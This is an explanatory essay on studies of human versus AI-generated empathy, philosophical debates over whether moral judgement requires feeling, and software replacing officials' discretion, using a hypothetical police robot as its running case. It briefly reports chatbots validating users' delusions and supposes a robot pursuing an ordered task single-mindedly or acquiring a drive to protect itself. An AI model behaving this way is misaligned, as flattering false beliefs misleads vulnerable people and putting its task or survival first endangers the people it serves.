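*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies that participants read, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. People who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated a reply lower if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

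In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. Labelling the reply as human raised empathy ratings by 0.34 on the standardised scale. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 participants, and found a difference of 0.47. People evidently still cared who wrote the reply, even though the AI's writing had improved.

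According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made hardly any difference when the AI's replies focused on understanding the person, but a clear difference when the replies focused on sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. So people seem fairly willing to accept that a machine has understood them, but not that it is moved or wants to help. Some participants even chose to wait for a human to read about their experience, although they knew they would get no reply.

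### Why these results don't conflict

Ovsyannikova's experiments mainly ask who writes better, and Rubin's ask what people make of the same writing when they believe it comes from a person. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested both at once. They took medical questions from an online forum, with one answer by a physician and one by a chatbot, and varied independently who had written the answer and who participants thought had written it. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

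| | Participants believed a physician wrote it | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot's answers scored about one point higher than the physician's, and answers scored about 0.3 points higher when people believed a physician had written them. Neither effect depended on the other, so they add together. A person can therefore prefer the chatbot's words and still value the belief that a human chose them.

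The one-point gap probably overstates what a chatbot would gain over a physician with time to spare. The physicians were answering strangers on a public forum, and people who analysed the answers without knowing their source found the physicians' answers far more rushed. The effect of the label is also a little uncertain because Ruben and colleagues excluded more than 1,000 of the 2,484 people they recruited, some for misremembering the supposed author. About twice as many of the remaining participants had the physician label as the chatbot label, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

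Other researchers now treat these as separate effects. In *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) conclude that people rate AI's language as more empathic but rate a text lower when they think AI wrote it. Their review covered 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*. An accompanying paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, likewise analyses the effect of the writer and the effect of the label separately.

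In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. Across four studies, participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, but they rated the responses higher when they chose the AI.

In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and later received real replies from the sources they had chosen. The AI led by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. Its lead was more than 0.8 in an earlier study that used imagined situations and replies by student assistants, but only about 0.2 when the researchers used imagined situations with carefully selected human replies. Good human writing therefore removes most of the AI's lead. Most of the writers were strangers, so these results don't show how the AI would compare with a friend,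 or with an officer who has known the man outside the shop for years.

### Voices, faces and gestures

A police robot would have to speak, and possibly gesture, in real time. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 people to imagine arriving late for work, then played them a recording of a rude supervisor, followed by a spoken message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but half thought it came from a co-worker and half from an AI.

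Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about being judged (3.00 against 3.45 out of 5) and felt less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). In a second experiment, the AI label also did better than a label describing a stranger at a support hotline. The researchers think people relax because they don't expect a machine to judge them, and are pleasantly surprised by its empathy because they don't expect much.

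These results are harder to reconcile with Rubin's, in which people felt better after a reply they attributed to a human. The situation may explain the difference. Someone who has just been told off may dread another person's opinion, while someone grieving or lonely may want it. Raveendhran and Foulk studied only minor upsets and remote support, and measured the effects immediately afterwards.

This benefit may not transfer to the police. The man outside the shop might well find a machine less threatening than an officer, but a police robot records what he does and reports it to people who can arrest him. If he understands this, he has good reason to feel judged.

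Research on robots with faces and bodies is older and less conclusive. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) describes studies in which people preferred robots and animated characters that responded to emotion with suitable expressions and gestures. When people played a game against one character, MAX, its calming gesture reduced their frustration, but they found it odd when MAX cheered their wins. The same display can evidently comfort someone or seem absurd, depending on the situation.

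Timing is another difficulty. According to Lim and Yalçin, robots still struggle to coordinate speech and movement in real time because of processing delays and hardware limits. A reply that would seem thoughtful on a screen could be useless to a panicking man if it came three seconds late.

### Is care worth less if it costs nothing?

People seem to value being comforted partly because it takes the other person's time and attention. Desmond Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship in which each can later turn to the other for help. A chatbot gives up nothing by comforting someone and will never need help in return. Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, distinguishes "thick" empathy from "thin" for much the same reason.

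Wenger and colleagues found some support for this. The more effort people thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies. But people thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or they may have actually believed that its long, attentive replies took more effort.

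Effort is probably better understood as evidence of care than as part of it. A father who finds it easy to comfort his daughter doesn't love her less than one who finds it exhausting. But with a stranger, effort is useful evidence, because people who don't care seldom stay for an hour. A robot's hour with the man isn't evidence of care, because the robot would spend just as long guarding a car park.

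People also look for signs of care because they want to know what will happen next. An officer who has spent an hour with the man may call the hospital the next morning to ask about him. A robot's kind words can be valuable in this way too, but only if the police force does what the robot says will be done. For example, if the robot tells him that his sister is coming, somebody has to go and get her.

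Care that takes no effort also has one large advantage, because it doesn't run out. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that people who comfort others for a living can suffer compassion fatigue and begin to avoid empathising. An officer may have little empathy left for the tenth person in crisis that week, and a robot's thin empathy might be better for that person.

### Does simulated care deceive people?

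A robot that says it is sorry invites the question of whether it really is. Lim and Yalçin note that people find it manipulative when other people fake emotion, and the theorist Sherry Turkle has strongly opposed machines that put up an emotional façade.

An obvious response is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Ovsyannikova's raters still preferred the AI's replies when they knew the source, so the replies' appeal doesn't depend on deceiving people about who wrote them. But people can know a machine is speaking and still feel that it cares. The highest-rated answers in Ruben's experiment were the chatbot's answers under a physician's name, so any organisation that wants good satisfaction scores has a reason not to disclose its use of AI.

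Others argue that whether a person feels comforted matters more than where the comfort comes from. Thornton compares such comfort to a placebo and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. A doctor who passes off a sugar pill as medicine may relieve the pain and still wrong the patient. Defenders can answer that human professionals also pretend. Plenty of tired officers have told a family they were sorry when they felt nothing, and few people would call that wicked. But families know that officers sometimes speak out of politeness, and they have much less experience of what a robot's apology means.

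Engineers might try to build a robot that really feels compassion. Lim and a colleague built a basic robot with internal states that stood for physical distress, and caregivers taught it through praise, comfort and prohibition. Building such a robot doesn't settle whether it could feel anything, and Lim and Yalçin doubt that anyone should want it to. It might suffer or acquire a drive to protect itself. Such a drive would be especially bad in a police robot, which is able to wait only because it has no life to protect.

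The robot would do better to make no claims about its own feelings. It can tell the man that he looks frightened, that nobody will rush at him and that his sister is on her way, if these things are true. Rubin's results suggest that little would be lost, because people accept understanding from a machine almost as readily as from a person.

Even so, an honest robot could mislead people about the consequences of talking to it. Raveendhran and Foulk cite evidence that people disclose sensitive information more readily to a virtual interviewer than to a real one. A suspect might confide in a sympathetic police robot because nobody seems to be judging him, and later hear the recording in court. The force would have to make the robot warn people that this could happen, even if the warning made it seem less sympathetic.

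### A kind manner and a kind decision

A compassionate manner is a way of speaking and behaving towards someone who is suffering, while a compassionate decision gives that suffering proper weight. A robot could express heartfelt regret while reporting a helmetless rider who was rushing a sick child to hospital, and an officer could let the same rider go without a kind word. The experiments on AI empathy are almost entirely about manner.

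Officers have little to decide when they tell a family that someone has died, so their manner matters a great deal. The job also suits a robot poorly, because it poses no danger to an officer and the family may need someone to share their shock. Rubin found that the human label mattered most for this kind of sharing. In one of the situations in Wenger's experiments, participants imagined arriving at their parents' house and learning that their father had died in his sleep, but imagining this for a minute is very different from hearing such news from the police.

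AI could still help the officer prepare. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which volunteers on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for their messages. Raters often found the messages written with this help more empathic than those written alone. An officer would do better to practise with such a tool than to read its sentences aloud, because Rubin's participants valued a person's reply less when they suspected AI had helped.

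Calming someone in crisis takes both the right manner and good decisions. The closest evidence is the comparison with crisis volunteers, which suggests that a model could give an officer or a robot good words to say. But the qualities that raters reward could be dangerous in a crisis. Ovsyannikova and colleagues measured how "validating" a reply was partly by whether it agreed with the person. If the man outside the shop believes that someone is trapped inside and that he must break in, the robot should take his fear seriously without agreeing with him. The Association for Psychological Science reports cases in which chatbots have validated delusions. The robot must also decide when to stop talking and when to back away, which ratings of written replies don't measure.

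Letting a minor offence go depends almost entirely on the decision, so a robot would need more than a warm voice to do it well. Whether officials should be allowed such leniency is a separate question about public office. None of these experiments gave an AI the chance to waive a penalty or give up anything else for the person's sake.

Evaluators could test a robot's mercy, like its moral competence, by changing the facts that matter. If the helmetless rider is late for a film instead of rushing a sick child to hospital, the robot should change its decision as well as its tone. The tests would also need to include people who don't explain themselves, such as the silent man outside the shop, because a robot might show mercy only to those who describe their troubles well.

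## Does moral judgement require feelings or consciousness?

A robot could make merciful decisions, even about people who can't explain themselves, without feeling anything for them. Some philosophers would deny that such a robot had made a moral judgement at all. Others think feelings are just how humans happen to make moral judgements, and that a machine could make them in another way.

Outside the shop, the robot's lack of feeling could matter in three ways. It could change the act itself, for example by leading the robot to rush at the man. It could make the robot less reliable, so that it chose well tonight but made more mistakes than a good officer over a thousand nights. Or it could affect only the act's moral worth, which is the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing for the right reason. The man has an obvious interest in what the robot does and how reliable it is, but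 he may not care how much credit it deserves.

"Consciousness" also has more than one meaning. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, the philosopher Jen Semler (2025) accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, meaning that its memory and reasoning can use the information it holds. The dispute is over phenomenal consciousness, which is how experience feels, such as the way pain hurts. Sentience usually means the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad.

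### Hume and Kant

David Hume gave the classic argument for feelings in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40):

1. Moral judgements move people to act.
2. Reason alone never moves anyone to act.
3. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone.

The officer can work out by reason that the man is deaf and that shouting is useless. According to Hume, knowing this gives him no motive to stop shouting unless he also cares about something, such as whether the man gets hurt. Hume thought that even the wrongness of a murder was not among the facts of the case, and that observers find it only by noticing their own disapproval.

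Hume's argument shows that an agent needs a motive, but whether the agent has to feel that motive is a separate question. Semler points out that many of Hume's modern followers define a desire by its function, which is to combine with beliefs to produce action. Hume himself wrote that some calm passions are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". A robot without feelings that consistently acted to keep the man safe might therefore have all the motive the argument requires.

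Immanuel Kant thought that moral requirements come from reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a man whose grief has left him with no sympathy for others, but who still helps them out of duty. Kant thought this help had a moral worth that help from natural kindness lacked. By Kant's reasoning, an exhausted officer who felt nothing for the man outside the shop, but protected him out of duty, would deserve the same credit.

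A robot that obeys a rule because a programmer installed it would still not be a moral agent for Kant, because he also required a moral agent to be free and to impose the moral law on itself. He did not dismiss feelings altogether. He thought that people who recognise the moral law feel respect for it, and he later wrote that a human being with no moral feeling would be morally dead. His argument is about where moral requirements come from and which acts deserve credit, so it gives no reason to expect a robot without feelings to treat the man badly.

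### Caring, anger and killing

Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscience, traces morality to biology. As Sharkey summarises her account, the brain chemistry of attachment leads mammals to extend their concern for themselves to their young and other kin. They feel "anxious and awful" when those they love are in danger. They also learn the practices of their group, because social approval is pleasant and rejection is painful. Sharkey adds that a robot without a living body can't feel pain or care about itself, so it has no concern to extend to anyone else.

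Even if human morality grew out of attachment, machines might reach moral judgements in some other way, just as calculators do arithmetic without the finger-counting people learned it by. Churchland's account is more useful as a description of what engineers would have to replace. A good officer feels alarm when a stranger is in danger, often before working out why, and the alarm overrides other aims. A robot would need something that interrupted its task just as dependably.

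The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that moral judgement requires emotion but not empathy. According to Sharkey, he thinks empathy is a weak and biased motive. An officer might, for example, empathise more with a shopkeeper he knows than with a confused stranger. Prinz thinks moral judgements are more likely to rest on emotions such as anger and disapproval. If he is right, an officer who judges that a colleague should stop shouting at a deaf man must be disposed to feel disapproval, and a robot that reported the colleague without that disposition would only be labelling the shouting as wrong.

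Some experiments seemed to support this view, because people exposed to something disgusting judged wrongdoing more harshly. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined such studies in 2015, they found an effect size of only about 0.11, which disappeared once they allowed for unpublished results. Even a large effect would have shown only that emotion can influence moral judgement, as hunger or tiredness might. As long as the colleague stops shouting, it makes no difference to the deaf man whether the robot's report counts as a judgement or a label.

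Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote in 2016 that robots lack compassion and "could not truly understand the value of any human life they chose to take", as Sharkey reports. People feel the weight of harming someone, which can stop them from killing without good reason. Docherty also doubted that robots could judge whether an attack was proportionate in a situation nobody had foreseen.

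Compassion can make right action more reliable because it can work as a safeguard when other safeguards have failed. If a supervisor orders an officer to shoot a man and the rules seem to permit it, the officer might still see the man's bewildered face and be unable to fire. Arkin replies that fear and anger make people fire when they shouldn't. Both effects are real, and philosophy can't determine which is larger. A robot without feelings would have neither, so its designers would have to replace compassion with something else, such as a strong presumption against killing that an order alone could not remove.

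### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths seem to offer a natural test of whether moral judgement requires feeling. Many reason well, but they show little guilt or sympathy.

Psychologists have tested whether psychopaths can distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones. Hitting a classmate is a moral wrong, and most people think it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Talking in class is a conventional wrong, so it becomes acceptable if the teacher allows it. Young children usually understand this difference.

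In 1995, the psychologist James Blair put such cases to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The other patients made the usual distinction, but the psychopaths largely failed to. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when they explained why an act was wrong.

Philosophers have often cited this study as evidence that people who lack moral feelings can't understand morality. But Blair had expected psychopaths to treat moral rules as conventions, and instead they treated conventions as moral rules. They insisted that even talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to show how well they had learned the rules, since patients in a secure hospital have good reason to appear reformed. If so, their answers are little evidence of whether they could tell moral rules from conventions.

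Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove this incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* They told 109 offenders how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs, so condemning everything would no longer make a good impression. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy scores did. In 2018, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined a larger body of research and found only weak correlations between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, about 0.16 for decisions in dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning. These correlations mean that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either.

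Blair's finding has therefore held up badly. But the 2012 test is also weak, because it asked offenders to match other people's classifications, which they could do by knowing what others disapprove of, much as the language model BERT learned to tell Goofus's behaviour from Gallant's. The results fit the common view that psychopaths know what counts as wrong but don't care much about it.

That would count against a police officer, but the comparison with robots is inexact. Psychopaths are conscious and can want money, excitement or revenge. With little concern for others to restrain them, they can do a lot of damage in pursuing these desires. According to Sharkey, Malle suggested that robots would need empathy less because they have no selfish tendencies to overcome. This is only partly reassuring, since a robot ordered to clear the doorway could pursue that task as single-mindedly as a person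 pursues money.

Researchers also disagree about what is wrong with psychopaths. Semler points out that they might be moral agents who behave badly, or that their poor self-control might be to blame rather than their lack of shared feeling. Studying human psychopaths can't settle how a machine with good self-control, no selfish desires and no feelings would behave.

### What autism shows

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that moral concern does not depend on empathy. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), she described autistic people as lacking empathy but often caring a great deal about treating others properly, and using explicit reasoning to work out how. Psychopaths also lack empathy, but they don't share this concern. Kennett concluded that a moral agent needs a concern to act on good reasons, which is closer to Kant's view than to Hume's.

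Her argument depends on a description of autism that now looks too simple. Semler reports an alternative from the philosopher Elisa Aaltola, who draws on work by Adam Smith (a modern researcher, not the economist). On this account, autistic people tend to have difficulty with cognitive empathy but share other people's feelings strongly, while psychopaths have the opposite pattern. Autistic people also differ greatly from one another, and some misunderstandings arise because other people misread them.

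If Aaltola's description is right, autism shows that someone can be deeply moral and still find other people hard to read, but not that moral concern is possible without affective empathy. An autistic officer might miss the fear in the man's expression, but once the sister had explained it, he might care as much as anyone and change his approach.

Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. This would rule out a robot that could read the man's fear but not share it. Semler replies that cognitive empathy could give such a robot all the morally relevant information. That seems right, but a con artist can have the same information, so the robot would also need a motive to use it for the man's benefit. Evidence from autistic people and psychopaths cannot show whether that motive has to be a feeling, because both groups have feelings.

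### Is behaving like a moral agent enough?

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) defend "mind-less morality", an approach that tries to avoid questions about minds altogether. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so.

Whether a robot meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features an observer considers. Suppose a robot shouts at several people who can't hear, and learns to use hand signals instead. Someone watching from the street would see it change its rules. An engineer who could see the whole learning program might see a single fixed procedure. For Floridi and Sanders, the robot can be an agent at the street observer's level but not at the engineer's. They then define a threshold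 for an agent's actions, and call the agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

This works for describing a robot's record but is poor at predicting what the robot will do next. A robot that always kept five metres from anyone holding metal could have a perfect record and still fail the first time someone needed it to step in. Somebody also has to set the threshold, which requires the moral judgement that the theory leaves out. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how people and computers differ.

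John Sullins, another philosopher, set slightly higher requirements in 2006. According to Sharkey, Sullins thought a robot was a moral agent if nobody directly controlled it, if people could explain its behaviour only by attributing intentions to it, and if its behaviour made sense only on the assumption that it had a responsibility to someone. A robot that waited outside the shop, asked the dispatcher about the man and sent for his sister might well meet all three conditions. But the conditions describe how people have to make sense of a robot, so a robot could meet them without understanding anything. A robot that rushed at the man to "protect" the shop might meet them too.

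Mark Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, recommends that people judge machines by appearance and performance, because people never observe one another's minds directly. Even a court that asks whether a defendant acted freely has to infer his state of mind from what he did and how he seemed. Coeckelbergh therefore proposes attributing "virtual" agency and responsibility to robots to the extent that they appear similar to humans.

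The man with the screwdriver shows the danger of relying on appearances, because he appears to be defying the police. Coeckelbergh can answer that some interpretations of appearances are better than others, and that a better one here would take the sister's call into account. Likewise, many varied rehearsals are better evidence about a robot than one performance. But this defence makes the theory less distinctive, since evaluators would be using appearances to find out what was going on inside.

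The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues that machines can't be moral agents but aren't morally neutral. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, lists five traditional conditions for moral agency and argues that computers meet four of them but can't meet the other, because they have no "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. They still have a kind of intentionality, because people design them for a purpose. Sharkey describes Johnson's example of a landmine that could assess its surroundings before it exploded. People would still have written its decision rules, so the mine should be evaluated morally together with its designer and user.

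In policing, this means that the robot, its manufacturer and the force that sent it form one moral entity. Johnson's view affects what investigators should examine if something goes wrong, but it gives no reason to expect the robot to treat the man any worse. She and Keith Miller later argued that no test could discover whether computers are "really" moral agents, and that people have to decide how to classify them. She worried that calling them agents would distract attention from the humans behind them.

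### Moral zombies

The most direct argument that machines need feelings comes from the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms partly resemble zombies, because they make some of the same decisions as people without feeling anything. Her argument is roughly this:

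1. An agent can act for a moral reason only if it values something.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons, and are not moral agents.

Véliz imagines a person asking a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it has responded to the person's reason. By the same reasoning, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. Véliz requires an agent to know what some pleasure and pain are like, but not to have felt every kind of pain. If she is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents are impossible, because they are supposed to be able to work out what is right without being conscious.

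Véliz's claim that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, is out of date. Today's language models regularly change their answers when a user explains why they should, and some refuse tasks on moral grounds. But her main point still holds, because a model can respond to an argument without feeling moved by it.

The second premise is the crucial one. Semler argues that people constantly understand the moral importance of things they haven't felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that another person is one. Nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but people can understand why hurting one might be wrong. Semler also borrows a test of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words and apply it to similar cases. A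 robot that knew why shouting didn't help a deaf man might work out, without having felt anything, that it also wouldn't help a tourist who didn't speak the language.

Véliz can reply that all the people in Semler's examples have felt something. Semler accepts that every known being with moral understanding has some consciousness, and that the argument is partly speculative. On Semler's argument, though, Véliz has to explain why having felt some pain should make such a difference.

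People born unable to feel physical pain, a rare condition, provide some relevant evidence. In *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied 12 such patients. The patients judged other people's pain from facial expressions about as well as a comparison group did, but tended to underestimate it in videos of injuries where the victims showed no visible or audible reaction. Unlike philosophical zombies, they still had other feelings, including emotional distress.

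The study counts against a strict version of Véliz's claim, because people who have never felt pain can often recognise it in others. It also suggests that an agent that can't feel pain might be less reliable when a person shows few signs of it. If an officer twists a man's arm and the man is too frightened to make a sound, a robot has much less evidence of his pain than if he had screamed. A human officer might still wince, because he knows how a twisted arm feels. A robot could use medical knowledge to make up for lacking that experience, but evaluators should test it on cases where people suffer silently.

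Véliz has a related worry that machines pursue stand-ins for moral aims. An engineer might tell a robot to avoid making people cry, as a stand-in for avoiding suffering. The robot would then object to vaccinating children because injections make them cry, and an exception for vaccines would not cover other cases like it. This is a serious problem for reliability, but it doesn't depend on the absence of feeling, since a person who avoids making others cry because he hates the sight of tears is also pursuing a stand-in.

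Other philosophers require less than Véliz does. In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) argues that a moral agent needs a body, the ability to learn, empathy and an orientation towards the good, but not humanlike consciousness. By empathy she mainly means recognising that others have thoughts and needs of their own, and valuing them. A robot could use sensors to detect stress in someone's voice or posture, but it would also have to distinguish a toddler in danger from a magazine rack. Empathy in DeBaets's sense combines cognitive empathy with concern for others, so it would be enough for the screwdriver case if engineers could build a robot that has this concern.

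Zombies behave exactly like humans by definition, so they don't show whether engineers could make a robot behave that well without giving it feelings. Semler asks what a zombie lacks that would excuse it from responsibility if it has hurt someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. Even if this zombie counts as a moral agent, a police force still has to test a robot to find out whether it behaves as well.

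### Acting for the right reasons

Many objections to armed robots depend on faults that better engineering might remove. *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) describes two arguments by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser that are meant to hold even without those faults. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so nobody can program a machine to have it. The second is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

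The argument about rules was aimed at machines like Arkin's governor, and it has less force against systems that learn from examples. Semler replies that if the difficulty lies in writing rules, it is an engineering problem and has nothing to do with consciousness.

The argument about reasons is harder to answer. Purves and colleagues imagine a racist soldier who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of another race. He attacks only legitimate targets, but most people would still object to sending him. They would also be uneasy about a soldier who obeyed every rule of war but felt nothing about killing. Purves and colleagues think a machine resembles this second soldier, because it can't treat anything as a reason the way a person does.

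In a police version, two officers wait outside the shop. One waits because the man may not have heard. The other despises mentally ill people and waits only because his body camera is on. The man is equally safe with either officer tonight, but the second may behave very differently when the camera fails. Much of the unease about bad motives comes from this kind of unreliability.

To isolate moral worth, suppose that the second officer's camera never fails and that he will always behave well. His contempt still seems to wrong the man, even if the man never finds out. But a robot has no contempt for anyone, so it is more like the unmoved soldier than the racist. The man might still lack someone who takes his safety seriously, and people disagree about how much that matters if he is otherwise treated the same.

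Purves and colleagues regard the absence of right reasons as a serious objection to letting machines make decisions about life and death, but accept that it could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than people. This is sensible. If a robot were much less likely to shoot the man by mistake, it would be odd to send a more dangerous officer just because the officer could deserve credit for not shooting him.

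A robot might also be able to act for the right reasons. Véliz quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly's view that someone deserves praise for a right act if they do it for the reasons that make it right. A robot that waited because the man might not have heard would seem to meet this standard, unless a reason has to be felt.

Susan and Michael Anderson, who built MedEthEx, argued in *Machine Ethics* (2007) that an ethical machine has to take people's feelings into account but need not have feelings itself, and that emotions often stop humans from doing what they know is right. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they call it an advantage that such machines are not full ethical agents. They don't want a machine to deserve praise or blame, or to be able to choose to act unethically, and they want people to hold its designers responsible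 if it does harm.

This suits a police force better than the search for an artificial person, since the force mainly needs the robot to recognise fear and respond to it properly. But the Andersons' machine would have to recognise feelings that people don't express, and give them enough weight when they conflict with its task. Shame, pity and guilt help human officers do this, though imperfectly. A robot might manage with other mechanisms, such as the response to blame that Malle suggested and that The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes for military robots.

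### Could a machine come to feel?

All these arguments are about machines without feelings, and would need revising if machines acquired feelings. Véliz thinks robots might one day have desires and values of their own, but only if they become sentient, which may require a body like a living one. Sharkey found little tangible evidence that anyone would ever build a robot that could feel pain, and thought that people on both sides of the question were relying largely on belief.

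The disagreement is partly about what produces feelings. A suitably organised computer might have them if they depend on how a system processes information, but it might only simulate them if they depend on metabolism, hormones or some other feature of living things. Asking a robot whether it has feelings wouldn't settle the matter, because language models have learned from human descriptions of pain and joy, and developers can train them to claim or deny feelings.

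A sentient robot would meet Véliz's basic requirement for moral agency, but it might still not care about the man with the screwdriver. Véliz calls sentience necessary but not sufficient because psychopaths can suffer and remain indifferent to the suffering of others. A police force would therefore have to test a sentient robot's decisions as carefully as any other robot's. It would also have duties towards the robot. Semler notes that philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient, meaning a being that others can wrong. A robot without feelings might be an exception, but one that could feel pain would be a moral patient, so the force would have to consider the risk to the robot before sending it to face the man.

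## What happens when software replaces the discretion of officials?

Nobody knows how a robot with police powers would treat the man outside the shop, because no force appears to have given a robot such powers. The closest evidence comes from agencies that have handed decisions about benefits and fines to software, and from courts where software advises judges. Most of this software was much simpler than a language model, but it took over from officials who, like police officers, could decide that the usual rule didn't fit someone's circumstances.

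### Correcting a law that is too general

Aristotle explained in the *Nicomachean Ethics* why somebody needs that power. Legislators must write laws in general terms, but people's circumstances vary so much that even a good law will sometimes give a bad result. His remedy was equity (*epieikeia*), which corrects a law where it fails because it is general. The judge decides as the legislator would have if he had been there and known the facts. Aristotle compared equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

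Equity is narrower than kindness because it depends on the law's purpose. A helmet law is meant to prevent deaths, which gives an officer a reason to let a rider with a sick child go, but not a rider who is late for a film, however likeable he is.

Individual justice requires officials to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. The computer scientist Reuben Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) similarly objects to predictive algorithms in courts because they rely on patterns in whole populations, while the law is supposed to evaluate the individual carefully.

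Human officials also generalise. An officer who guesses that a man with a screwdriver is a burglar is judging him by other men with screwdrivers. But people can also notice a fact that nobody planned for and treat it as a reason. Binns's argument is therefore strongest against software with fixed inputs, which can't use a fact it has no field for. It is weaker against a language model, which can process an unexpected explanation in ordinary words, though it may give that explanation too little weight.

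### From the counter to the design office

Two Dutch scholars of public administration, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how the officials Lipsky had described lost their discretion to computers. One of their cases was the Dutch system of student grants:

| Period | What officials did | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1960s | Judged each student's talent and need, and sometimes rang to ask how the course was going | Nothing |
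| Early 1980s | Mostly pressed a button to accept the result | Proposed a decision |
| After 1986 | Typed in forms, and reconsidered a case if the student objected | Made the decision and printed it |
| From the late 1990s | Designed the system, answered questions and handled objections | Increasingly took its data straight from students and other agencies |

Their other case was speeding. Until 1990, a Dutch patrol officer who stopped a speeding driver could just give a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras photographed number plates and a computer sent out fixed fines. The law no longer allowed a reduction, even if a sign had been missing. A robot that fined helmetless riders automatically would work in much the same way.

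According to Bovens and Zouridis, the discretion passed to the people who designed the systems. A designer still has to decide what a vague word in a law means, but does so once for everybody, usually without meeting any of the people affected. For example, when designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, they chose an interpretation that a court later rejected. A designer who lists screwdrivers as bladed weapons decides how every robot in the city will classify both the man outside the shop and any electrician carrying one to work.

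This change had advantages. Under the old system, officials might give a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. The computer had no information about how students arrived. *Digital discretion*, a literature review, likewise suggests that automation can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones.

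But a system that prevents exceptions for bad reasons also prevents them for good ones. Bovens and Zouridis therefore recommended hardship clauses, which let officials depart from the standard result in special cases. They also wanted agencies to publish their decision rules so that people could check them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Two years later, the Dutch government rejected such a clause. It was preparing a law on means-tested benefits, including a childcare allowance. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended letting the tax office deviate from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet replied, in effect, that the office had so many payments to make that it should operate like a machine. This account comes from *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives. Parliament passed the law without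 a general hardship clause.

Officials used the software mainly to choose whom to check. A model trained on correct and incorrect applications used several dozen indicators to flag suspect ones, which officials then examined by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found the model discriminatory for this reason, at least between March 2016 and October 2018. In 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful data processing (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

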